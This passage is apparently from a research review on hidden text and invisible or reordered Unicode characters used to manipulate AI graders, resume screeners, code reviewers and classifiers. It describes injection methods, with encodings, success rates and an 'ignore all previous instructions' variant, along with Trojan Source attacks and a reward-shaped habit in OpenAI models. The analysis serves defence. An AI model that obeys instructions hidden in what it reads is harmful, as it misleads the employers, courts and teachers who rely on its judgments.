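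The argument concerns both accuracy and the chance each side has in an adversarial system to hear and answer what the other tells the court. A hidden instruction lets one party address the court's software without the opponent or the judge knowing, so the opponent can't object and the judge can't discount it.

Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped he was wrong, since suppliers might already strip hidden text by default. The Connecticut case shows that a litigant would try it, but not whether a court's tool would follow the hidden instructions, because no such tool was processing the filings. Techdirt reports that some lawyers have run their own tests, in which some models pointed out the hidden text and others did not. Opposing lawyers are also exposed, since many now routinely run incoming documents through AI, according to Harris Beach Murtha.

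### How many CVs contain hidden text

Published figures on hidden text in job applications range from 1% to 41%, mostly because they count different things. The best documented figure comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched CVs held by hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the research. Two other companies gave estimates to the *New York Times* for an article that The Star republished as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Fortune (2025) describes a survey by one of them, the hiring platform Greenhouse.

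| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Share with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 CVs from July 2019 to December 2025 | 1.0% |
| Greenhouse, in The Star | CVs the company reviewed in the first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, in The Star | CVs the company scans with AI | about 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey, in Fortune | US job seekers who say they have used it | 41% |

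Zhang and colleagues' program looked for text too small or too faint to see, then used a language model to judge whether each passage was a deliberate manipulation. It flagged 2,030 CVs. Based on a manual check, they estimate that 86% of such flags are correct. They still call 1% a lower bound because the program may miss cases. They inspected 100 CVs that neither this program nor a second one had flagged, and found no hidden text. But if 2% of the unflagged CVs had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have included none about 13% of the time. The true share could be slightly below 1% or well above it.

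In over 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text was a list of skills, invented experience or sentences copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions. This keyword trick is old, and 0.6 to 0.8% of CVs already contained such text between 2019 and 2023, mostly before language models screened applications. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection, although a hidden list of programming languages doesn't instruct a model to do anything. By their breakdown, about 140 of the CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

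The share peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 in the longer of their two datasets and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news article about the same study, reports a sevenfold rise in the number of doctored CVs between July 2024 and November 2025. These findings would both be true if the total number of CVs grew about tenfold, since the share fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% in the dataset covering those months.

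ManpowerGroup's 10% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Max Leaming, its head of data science, told The Independent that the figure covers CVs scanned with one new system and that the share of all CVs is probably in single digits. Harmless leftovers, such as watermarks from conversion software, probably don't explain the difference either, since hireEZ's first, purely visual check flagged only about 2% of CVs. The survey's 41% counts people instead of documents. Someone who sends out one doctored CV and fifty clean ones counts as a user of hidden text in the survey, though only one of their 51 CVs contains any. The 41% also depends on what respondents understood by hidden text, so I would not read it as a measure of how many CVs contain it.

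### Whether it gets anyone an interview

Applicants who tell reporters about the trick tend to be those for whom it seemed to work. One graduate in The Star's article sent her ordinary CV to roughly 60 employers and got one interview. She then added hidden praise, applied to about 30 more and got six. If the CV had made no difference, at least six of the seven interviews would fall in the second batch by chance only about once in 200 tries. But many people have tried this, and her second batch of applications also went to different jobs at a different time. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) says "Who knows" about whether hidden text caused the interviews in a similar success story from Reddit.

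People in the hiring industry disagree about whether hidden text works. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that hidden prompts don't influence hiring software. According to Fortune (2024), a ManpowerGroup executive asked about hidden keywords answered "Does it work? Yeah". He added that the trick isn't foolproof. Neither claim is backed by a test. Zhang and colleagues had the real CVs but not the hiring decisions, and for ethical reasons they did not try the hidden text on working systems.

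In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test on 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. They paired each profile with up to five suitable jobs and had language models rate every pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. Then they added an instruction, invisible keywords, invented experience or text that manipulates the job requirements, and tried each in four different places. An attack succeeded if the rating rose by at least one class. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. A warning in the model's prompt reduced successful attacks by only 10.1% and increased wrongful rejections of honest applicants by 12.5%.

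This shows that language models can be swayed once they receive the text. Commercial software often sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education and matches keywords before a model judges anything. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an instruction tends to get lost at that stage, while a hidden "10 years Python experience" ends up in the right field. That would explain why applicants prefer keywords, but nobody has tested it on these hiring systems.

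In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) reports an even higher success rate, with every injection, hidden or visible, manipulating an unprotected screener. But the 104 documents were synthetic, and the screener was a simulation that Barach had programmed to obey instructions from a set list, so the 100% reflects how he built the simulation. Barach also summarises a more useful controlled study by other researchers, in which injected self-promotion raised applicants' rankings when candidates were about equally good and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

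### A quiz with a sixth problem

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave a working commercial assistant an algebra quiz with and without hidden text. None of these job-market figures comes from such a comparison. Quiz A had five problems and an optional challenge. Quiz B looked the same when displayed, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem (solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0), a question about which AI model was reading, a request for a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*. In the text layer, two of the visible questions were also in reverse order.

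Howard gave each PDF to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With Quiz A, both solved the five problems and the challenge. With Quiz B, both also solved the sixth problem correctly, getting t = 3 or t = 8.

The comparison is clean because the visible pages, the request and the assistants were the same. In the notation of the first section, h(A) = h(B) and g(A) ≠ g(B). The result is also easy to interpret because no assistant would produce that particular equation by accident, whereas a reviewer model's rating can vary by chance.

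Still, each assistant took each quiz only once. If each solved the hidden problem in half of all runs, both would do so in one experiment out of four, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. Quiz B also differed from Quiz A in several hidden ways, and the other additions may have made the assistants more or less suspicious. Howard could not observe how either assistant processed the PDF. The assistants were also writing answers rather than grading them.

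Both assistants noticed something odd. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, and then gave the solution. That rule worked for the hidden commands, since neither sheet included the line from the film, a signature or a visible answer about the model's identity. But the sixth problem wasn't a command to an AI. It looked like part of the material Howard had asked them to work on, and he hadn't specified whether text missing from the page belonged to the quiz. Howard objects that hidden text in the file enlarged the assignment. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss the sixth problem, as it would miss hidden skills in a CV, because neither is a command.

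Because both sheets disclosed the extra problem, a teacher who read them could delete it. If another program used either sheet as an answer key and marked the quiz out of six, every student would lose marks for a problem they never saw.

Teachers have also hidden text from students. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid white text in a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution, instructing an AI to include nonsense about Madagascar. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports that 32 of 35 students handed in answers with lines such as "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon." They failed that part of the exam. Gibson let them contest the grade, and two did. As with ICML's trap for reviewers, the count is a minimum. A student who uses a screen reader, which reads text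 aloud whatever its colour, might also come across the instruction without cheating.

### Who is harmed and who can check

| | Who is harmed if it works | Who can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The opposing party | The court, the other side and anyone who downloads the file | Loss of electronic filing, after a warning and a hearing |
| Job application | Other applicants | The employer and its software supplier | Often rejection, at the recruiter's discretion |
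| Howard's quiz | A teacher who relies on the answer sheet, and the students | The teacher, by comparing the sheet with the printed quiz | None, since it was an experiment |

The opposing party in a lawsuit has both the file and a reason to inspect it. Koebler's news site, 404 Media, downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's website and also found the hidden text. Rejected job applicants have the most to lose from hidden text in competitors' CVs, but they never see those CVs and so can't check them.

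The penalties in hiring are also much less predictable. Natalie Park, who recruits for Commercetools, told the *New York Times* she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects those candidates. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found an instruction when he turned all the text in a CV black. He phoned the applicant to talk about it, but the applicant didn't get the job. Taylor said some managers see the trick as deceitful and others as a stroke of genius. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers behind the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some people may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. Elliott was able to explain himself at a hearing, but an applicant rejected over such a template may never learn why.

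## Invisible and reordered Unicode characters

The hidden text in the court filings and CVs used ordinary letters that were hard to see because of their colour or size. Plain text has no colour or type size, but it can still differ from what the screen shows, because some Unicode characters take up no space, look like other letters or change the order in which nearby characters appear. Anyone can paste such text into a web form, a chat window or a program's source code, and turning all the letters black won't reveal it.

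### Four differences and their ordinary uses

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, divided these differences into four classes:

| Class | Example | A person sees | A program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | "fool" with a zero-width space inside | fool | two fragments with a character between them |
| Lookalike letters | "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter in place of an "a" | paypal | a word in two alphabets |
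| Deletion characters | an extra letter followed by a backspace | the text without the extra letter | the extra letter and the backspace |
| Direction marks | an account number stored backwards | 1234 | 4321, with marks around it |

All four have legitimate uses. Persian is written in the Arabic script, in which most letters connect to the next one. Some Persian words have a prefix or ending that should not connect to the rest of the word but should not be separated from it by a full space either, so writers type a zero-width non-joiner there. The zero-width joiner makes characters connect, and it is also used to build emoji. A man, a woman and a girl with joiners between them appear as a single family picture, although the string has five code points. The invisible tag characters that Language Log demonstrated were originally meant to label a text's language, and some emoji now use them,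 including the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

Lookalike letters exist because alphabets share shapes. The Cyrillic "а" looks identical to the Latin "a" in most fonts, but it needs its own code point so that software can sort and spell-check Russian. When Boucher and colleagues put a Cyrillic "а" into "paypal" and used Google Translate to translate it into Russian, they got the word for "father". Letters within one alphabet can also look alike. In July 2000 a fraudster registered a web address that spelled "paypal" with a capital I in place of the final lowercase L.

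Backspace and carriage return date from printers and text terminals, where they moved the printing position back so that new characters could replace old ones. Windows text files still use a carriage return at the end of every line. Deletion characters are the hardest of the four to use in an attack, because most systems leave out the deleted text when a person copies from the screen, so an attacker has to send the stored characters directly to the model.

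Direction marks are necessary because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, while an English name or a number inside an Arabic sentence runs from left to right. Unicode's standard procedure for ordering mixed text sometimes produces the wrong order, for example by putting a bracket on the wrong side of a name, and the writer can correct it with an invisible mark. Some of these marks force a direction on any text, including English, so a number can be stored backwards and still appear the right way round. Boucher and colleagues gave a translation system a sentence that seemed to ask for money to be sent to account 1234, and the French translation named account 4321.

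Invisibility also depends on the font, since its designer can draw a symbol for a normally invisible character. Software usually shows a box or question mark for a character missing from the font, so an attacker can't assume that a rare character will be invisible.

### What a few characters do to a classifier

*Bad Characters* is the best-known early study of these differences, but parts of the idea are older. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that lookalike characters sharply reduced the performance of language systems but hardly affected people. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months before *Bad Characters*, tested zero-width characters on commercial text services. It also mentions a 2018 phishing campaign in which attackers put such characters into web addresses to get past Microsoft's email protection. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues brought the four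 classes together and tested them on eight models, three of them commercial and closed.

Several of those models were graders in the sense used here. A toxicity classifier, for example, gives a comment a score that a website can use to decide whether to remove it. One classifier rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic. Adding extra letters and the deletion characters that erase them lowered the score to 8.2% without changing the visible sentence.

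Boucher and colleagues found such strings by automated trial and error. Their program started with 32 random ways of altering a sentence, kept those that changed the model's output most, and combined them for up to ten rounds. It never used the model's internals. The search took about seven minutes per sentence for translation. A single alteration often reduced a model's performance significantly, and three made most models useless. A reordering counts as one alteration, although it inserts ten characters. Every system they tested was vulnerable to at least three of the four classes.

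The cause is the step that turns characters into tokens. A zero-width space inside a word can make the tokenizer split the word in two, and many models of that time replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a generic "unknown" token. Search engines had a similar problem. Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" but none for the same phrase containing 250 invisible joiners.

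Spam filters still face this problem. In September 2026, Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported for Microsoft that phishers were using invisible characters to break up words before email filters could scan them (*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*). Microsoft had been looking for prompt injection but found tag characters inside words such as "funding" (The News International, *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick*, 2026). Messages matching Microsoft's search pattern rose from about 21,000 on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day.

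According to BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026), the campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day, and other checks, such as sender reputation and message links, still caught more than 99%. If that share held on the peak day, fewer than 24,000 messages got through. A filter that relied only on keywords would have done much worse, and many graders have nothing comparable to sender reputation to check.

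*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and lookalike letters also arrived intact in text messages, over both SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

### Whether language models follow an invisible instruction

The phishers used invisible characters to damage words, but a long enough row of them can also spell out a sentence. In March 2026, *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether language models would read such a sentence and follow its instructions. The title refers to the website puzzles that people can solve and programs supposedly can't, since here the program receives a message that people can't see.

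Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a particular wrong word. He used two encodings. The first writes each letter as eight binary digits, using one invisible character for zero and another for one. The second replaces each letter with the matching invisible Unicode tag character. A twelve-character instruction therefore takes 96 invisible characters in the first encoding and 12 in the second.

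The models also got one of four levels of help in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question:

- no hint that there was anything hidden
- a statement that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction
- the complete rules for decoding them
- the complete rules, with hidden text that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions

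Each question had nine versions, an unaltered control and one for each combination of two encodings and four levels, which made 270 cases in total. Five models answered each case with and without a tool for running Python programs, usually three times in each condition, producing 8,308 outputs. A matching script counted an output as compliant if it contained the hidden answer but not the correct one.

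The table shows compliance rates, averaged over all hint levels. The last two columns also average over runs with and without Python.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Binary encoding | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
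| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Python made such a difference because a simple program can decode the characters by looking up each one's code point and converting it to a letter with basic arithmetic. The compliant answers typically included a short program that did this. Without the tool, a model has to recognise a pattern in a long run of unusual tokens, which is laborious.

Python alone made little difference, though. Without a hint, compliance was at most 1.1% when models had no Python and 0 to 11% when they did. The high rates came from runs that combined Python with a hint, where Opus 4 followed the tag instructions every time and the binary ones 48 to 68% of the time. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the binary instructions but almost none of the tag instructions. Graves suspects that the two companies' tokenizers treat these characters differently. He didn't check this,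 but anyone with access to the tokenizers' vocabularies easily could.

The runs without a hint are the relevant ones for a grader that scores other people's submissions, because an author can hide text in a manuscript but normally can't add decoding rules to the journal's system prompt. Graves treats the hinted runs as a measure of what models can decode. The hinted runs would also apply where an attacker controls part of the prompt, such as the description of a tool the model uses.

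The second hint level, however, is a little worrying for anyone defending a judge, because a developer might write much the same thing as a warning. The hint names the code points and says that they encode an instruction. With Python available, this was enough for Opus 4 to decode the tags and obey them. A warning would presumably work better if it also told the model not to follow what it decodes, but the study did not test this.

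Graves also compared a plain hidden instruction with one telling the model to ignore everything before it. The second version seemed to lower compliance for Opus 4, from 32.0% to 23.9%, and for GPT-5.2, from 11.8% to 6.1%, but to raise it for Sonnet 4, from 43.7% to 59.6%. The comparison is unfair because the second version always came with complete decoding rules, while the averages for the plain instruction appear to include runs with partial hints or none, since they fit the overall rates only if those runs are counted. Sonnet's rise may therefore come from better hints. The falls for the other two models are more convincing because they happened despite the better hints, and they agree with what Zhou and colleagues found when GPT-5 reviewed papers containing a similar phrase.

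This is one independent researcher's study of five models from two companies, and newer models have since replaced them. Its tasks were also very simple. Answering a trivia question with the wrong colour does no harm, and a judge might respond quite differently to a hidden request for full marks. The study's grading script marked only 62 to 90% of the answers to unaltered questions correct, and Haiku's share fell from 82% to 62% when Python was available. Graves attributes the drop to long answers that the script failed to match, not to ignorance. The script could have missed some compliant answers for the same reason.

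### Source code that runs in a different order

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) applied direction marks to computer programs. Programmers usually review each other's changes on a screen, but a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reads the characters in the order the file stores them.

Most programming languages reject stray control characters but allow almost anything inside quoted text and comments, which are notes for human readers. An attacker can place direction marks there so that code looks like a comment or a comment looks like code. In one of Boucher and Anderson's examples, a function appears to withdraw 50 from a bank balance of 100. The command that ends the function looks like a word in the comment above the withdrawal, but in the stored order it comes after the comment, so the function ends before the withdrawal and the balance stays at 100.

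This worked in twelve programming languages. In ten of them, two functions could also have names that looked the same but differed in one Cyrillic letter. Zero-width characters in function names mostly failed because nearly all the compilers reported an error.

In this case the person gets the misleading view. The computer runs the characters in their stored order, and a language model reviewing the file also receives them in that order, so it may notice something a human reviewer can't see. The stored order matters for a program because it determines what will run, whereas an employer wants to judge a CV by the page the applicant visibly submitted.

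Boucher and Anderson tested common tools in October 2021, before announcing the problem. The code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket displayed the deceptive order in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, and so did the editor Visual Studio Code. On Mac and Linux, the editor vim showed the direction marks as numbers, which made the deception visible. Boucher and Anderson kept the problem secret for 99 days after first reporting it, so that the makers could fix their software. TechTarget quotes them as saying that about half the compiler maintainers they contacted were working on a fix or had promised one. It also reports complaints that ways of hiding code had been known for years. Boucher and Anderson mention precursors, including direction marks that disguised the type of an email attachment, but most toolmakers had not used this knowledge to protect their users.

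Many of the largest compilers, editors and hosting sites have since added protections. GitHub, for example, puts a warning above files that contain direction marks. Some compilers now report an error or a warning. The Rust compiler already warned about names with confusable letters from different alphabets when Boucher and Anderson tested it. Their website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, recommends that editors and hosting sites flag direction marks and confusable letters with visible symbols or warnings.

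### Asking GPT models about altered code

Programmers increasingly ask language models to review code. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) tested how well this works when someone has altered the code's characters without changing how it looks on the screen. The researchers asked three GPT models whether each of 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises matched its description, yes or no, and the correct answer was always yes. They then altered the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each program in one of four ways, corresponding to the classes in *Bad Characters*.

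All three models answered yes for every unaltered program. This table shows how often they still did so after the changes, averaged over the five amounts:

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 70.9% | 69.2% | 0.7% |
| Invisible characters | 54.6% | 57.7% | 1.0% |
| Reordering | 43.7% | 33.1% | 0.8% |
| Deletion characters | 34.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

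The two older models mostly got worse as the alterations increased. With deletion characters, the June 2023 model fell from 60% correct at the lowest amount to 15% at the highest. Lookalike letters may seem less harmful than they are, because Wen and colleagues could only replace letters that have an identical-looking substitute, so a program "100% altered" this way still contained many of its original characters.

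GPT-4o answered no almost every time, even when only a fifth of the program was altered. Wen and colleagues think OpenAI may have added a safeguard that makes the model reject text with suspicious characters. If so, its near-zero score is a success, since rejecting strange code is safer than approving most of it. But the model could only answer yes or no, so these results don't show whether it detected the characters, couldn't interpret the program, or correctly determined that the stored text wouldn't run. Asking for a one-sentence explanation would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

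The perfect scores on the unaltered programs are weaker evidence than they appear. Wen and colleagues included no programs with a wrong description, so a model that always said yes would also have scored 100%. For the same reason, the older models' lower scores could partly be due to the models becoming more likely to answer no whenever a text looks odd.

Wen and colleagues also point out that copying code can remove some of these characters. A model might then review one version while the programmer runs another. If the model mistakenly approves the altered version, that approval carries over to the clean copy, which the model never reviewed.

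### OpenAI's narrow spaces

These characters can also get into text without an attacker. In April 2025, Rumi Technologies reported that OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini were writing narrow no-break spaces in their answers, especially long ones such as essays. This legitimate character prevents a line break and leaves a smaller gap than usual. French typesetters put it before question marks, and it can keep a number and its unit together. In many fonts it is hard to tell from an ordinary space, but it has a different code point.

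Users noticed the narrow space when their software displayed it differently from a regular space. In a post about GPT-5 on OpenAI's forum, a user named Patrik reported that several Mac applications displayed it at about a fifth of the normal width, so words ran together. He found it in table and section headings and sometimes in ordinary sentences, even when he continued old conversations that had never contained it. Another user with the same problem had started asking the model in every prompt not to use narrow spaces.

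Many people assumed that OpenAI was secretly watermarking its text so that others could later recognise it as machine-written. One commenter in the discussion *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025) guessed that AI companies would want such marks to prove that competitors had trained on their outputs. According to *Unseen Marks*, by the analyst firm Aragon Research, OpenAI told Rumi that the spaces were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", not a watermark. The firm is not fully convinced because the placement looked systematic, though systematic placement would also be expected if the model had picked up a typesetting rule. Anyone can remove the characters with find-and-replace, as the firm notes, so they would make a poor watermark.

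OpenAI's explanation is short and second-hand, but it is compatible with how the company made these models. OpenAI describes large-scale reinforcement learning in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which covers their training and safety. Patrik also found that the narrow space has its own token, so a model can write it in a single step.

The habit of using narrow spaces may have survived training because no evaluator noticed it. The spaces would have looked ordinary to people comparing answers, and an automated grader may have converted them to ordinary spaces before scoring. Either way, an answer with narrow spaces would get the same score as one without them, so training would not have discouraged them. Nobody has published evidence for this hypothesis. It also doesn't explain how the habit began, since equal scores don't make a character more common. The habit could have come from, for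 example, carefully typeset documents in the training data or chance early in training.

Alternatively, a grader may have detected the spaces and rewarded them, as has happened with a different habit. Later OpenAI models began mentioning goblins often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* calls this an example of how rewards shape behaviour unexpectedly. The cause was a reward meant to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, possibly because OpenAI reused some outputs as training material.

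OpenAI could run the same test on the spaces by replacing the narrow ones with ordinary ones in a set of answers and comparing the scores. Equal scores would support the idea that the narrow spaces had no effect on grading, while higher scores for the answers with narrow spaces would suggest that grading had encouraged their use.

### Deleting, normalising, displaying or rejecting

The simplest fix is to delete suspicious characters before the grader reads the text. This works well for a stray zero-width space after "Paris" and for instructions written in tag characters. According to Language Log, the blogging software WordPress removes tag characters from the text it stores. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage emoji and the scripts of India, where joiners affect how letters combine. The family emoji would split into three people, letters that should stay separate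 in Persian words would connect, and the flag of Scotland would become a plain black flag.

Deleting the characters also fails for two of the four classes. Direction marks can make an account number stored as 4321 display as 1234, and removing them leaves 4321. Removing a backspace leaves the letter it was meant to erase. To recover what the person saw, the grader's software would have to either apply the direction marks and backspaces and pass on the resulting text, or capture the displayed text as an image and read it back with OCR.

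Normalising means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. Unicode defines four such forms, which *Data interference* (2025) summarises. Two merge only sequences that should look and behave identically, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. The other two also merge characters that share a meaning but look different. They turn the narrow no-break space into an ordinary one, which would let an exact-match script accept "10 km" from a model that writes narrow spaces. But they also turn 2⁵ into 25, which is a serious error in a maths test.

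None of the four Unicode normalisation forms changes a zero-width space, a tag character, a backspace, a direction mark or a Cyrillic "а", so normalising the text may do little to protect a grader. Lookalikes need a separate table of confusable letters, and applying it to all text would turn real Russian words into nonsense. It is safer to look for words that mix alphabets, as the Rust compiler does with names.

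Displaying the characters as symbols or code points leaves the text intact and lets a person decide whether they are harmful. This suits code review, where a person is already reading the text and direction marks are rare. In an Arabic document, the symbols would appear in many harmless places, and readers would soon ignore them. With an automated grader, nobody sees the display unless the software passes doubtful cases to a person.

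Rejecting the text is the strictest option. Boucher and Anderson think a ban on direction marks in source code would be acceptable in most settings, because programmers who need one in their program's output can write it as a visible code. They prefer a milder rule that rejects only marks whose effect isn't ended before the comment or quotation closes. This would still allow Arabic comments but stop them from rearranging the code around them. Similarly, Graves suggests filtering the patterns that hidden messages use instead of whole categories of characters. A single joiner in a Persian word is correct spelling, but no language uses a run of 96 zero-width characters.

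| Repair | What it handles well | What it breaks or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Stray zero-width spaces, messages in tag characters | Breaks some emoji, Persian and Indian scripts; leaves reversed text reversed and "erased" letters in place |
| Normalising | Narrow spaces, accents stored in two ways | Can change mathematical notation; misses all four classes |
| Displaying | Code that a person reviews | Clutters Arabic and Hebrew; needs a human reader |
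| Rejecting | Anything on the list of forbidden characters | Turns away honest text, including accidental copies from web pages |

In reinforcement learning, the choice also affects what the policy learns. If the software deletes or normalises the characters before scoring, the grader receives the same text with or without them, and the policy can keep writing them for its users. Rejecting such outputs or deducting a few points discourages this. A better approach would be to clean the text for the main score and subtract a small separate penalty for characters that have no use in the language of the answer. A correct "Paris" followed by an invisible character would then still earn nearly full marks, and the policy would gradually learn to leave the character out.

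## Generated web pages judged from code and from the screen

Hidden text gives a grader words that people don't see. With generated web pages, the grader is more likely to miss something that a person notices at once, such as an empty screen or a button that doesn't work, because many graders read only the page's code.

A language model that builds a web page writes HTML for the contents, CSS for their size, colour and position, and JavaScript for what happens when someone clicks or types. The page appears only when a browser runs this code, and code that reads well can still fail then. Many modern pages start almost empty, and JavaScript fills in the contents. If the script hits an error first, the visitor gets a blank page, even though every heading and paragraph is in the code. Elements can also overlap, because the space a text needs depends on the font and the width of the window. A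 picture placed 300 pixels from the top may sit below a two-line heading on a wide screen but cover the heading's third line on a narrower one. A button can look right but do nothing when clicked, because its appearance and behaviour usually come from different parts of the code.

Two pages that display differently normally have different code, so a judge that reads the code isn't quite blind to these faults in the sense of the first section. But it has to predict what a browser would do with that code, which is hard even for programmers. A judge that gets a screenshot can see how the page looks, but it is blind to whether a button works, because a working button and a broken one look the same in a screenshot.

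### Code and screenshots in WebDevJudge

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested how well language models predict which of two web pages people prefer. They started from a public collection of 10,501 requests, each with pages by two language models and a user's vote. They removed duplicates, unclear or harmful requests, requests that needed little interaction, and pages that failed to run. They sampled 700 of the remaining 1,713 pairs and kept 654 after a manual check.

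The users' votes were unreliable. When two experts compared 100 of the pairs again, they agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the votes only 53% of the time. Li and colleagues then had a language model write a checklist for each request, with about 30 yes-or-no items on the page's purpose, visible elements and interactive behaviour. With the checklist at hand, two experts operated both pages and chose the first, the second or a tie. They agreed on 89.7% of a sample. Some of that increase comes from giving both experts the same checklist, so the labels partly reflect what is on it.

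This table shows how often five models agreed with the experts' labels when they compared two pages directly:

| Judge | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Average | 60.3% | 66.8% | 68.1% |

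Human evaluators agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot to the code raised the models' scores by only 1.3 points on average, while removing the code lowered them by 3.7 to 10.7 points.

The screen may matter more than this comparison suggests. The screenshot showed only how the page looked when it first loaded. The experts' guidelines also ranked working features above looks unless the request was about design, which favours a judge that can read the JavaScript. Most importantly, the researchers had already used an image model to remove blank pages and pages with obvious errors. Together with a second check for pages that failed to load, this cut the collection from 2,460 pairs to 1,713. The test therefore left out the pages for which seeing the screen would have helped most.

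### Judges that operate the page

Li and colleagues also gave the checklists to UI-TARS-1.5, a model that looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. It tested each page against the checklist, and the page with the better results was chosen. These choices matched the experts' labels 60.6% of the time, no better than GPT-4.1, which reached 60.9% when it scored pages one at a time from code and a screenshot.

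A second test helps to explain this. It consisted of 502 single tasks, such as editing a question in a text field, of which 279 worked and 223 didn't. From the published precision and recall, one can work out roughly how many mistakes each judge made:

| Judge | Broken features passed | Working features failed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 97 | 28 | 125 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 42 | 83 | 125 |

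GPT-4.1 often judged that code worked because it seemed to do the job. UI-TARS accepted broken features less often, but it treated its own failure to find a control or complete a step as a fault in the page. Controls that did nothing were the most common fault, at 35.9% of the broken tasks.

Newer agents do somewhat better. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,858 pairs of pages that real users had voted on. An agent performed up to 30 actions on each page, and a judge compared the recordings. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with the users was 65.6% from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the recording as well. With GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge, neither the screenshot nor the recording made a significant difference. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model is tuned for code and makes poor use of images.

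With ties excluded, a coin toss would score 50%, and noisy labels may explain why the score was only 69.1%. The labels are single votes by users, and when *WebDevJudge*'s experts rechecked such votes, they agreed with only 77.4% of them, even without ties. If the votes in the newer collection are about as noisy, a judge with an expert's taste would score around 77%, and 3.5 points is a fair part of the distance to that score. *WebCraftBench* (2026) fits this explanation. After annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes, its scores, which come from testing the pages, matched human preferences on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%).

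Operating the page helps more when the question has a definite answer. Chi and colleagues also collected 412 requirements for computer games, for example that the player must be able to stand on platforms, and checked by hand whether each one was met. GPT 5.6 Sol correctly identified 63.0% of the unmet requirements from the code and 71.1% when it could also play the game. For the requirements that were met, the figures were 91.0% and 92.1%.

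When a test specifies the exact action, automated checks come close to human judgment. In *Video2Code* (2026), a browser-based check of whether an action worked agreed with people 96.0% of the time, and in *LongWebBench* (2026) a similar check agreed with people on 89% of 455 steps. Automated judgments of appearance are less reliable. Even for actions that both the check and the people considered successful, only 70.2% of *Video2Code*'s visual similarity scores were within ten points (out of 100) of the human scores.

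### Video and code in WebVR

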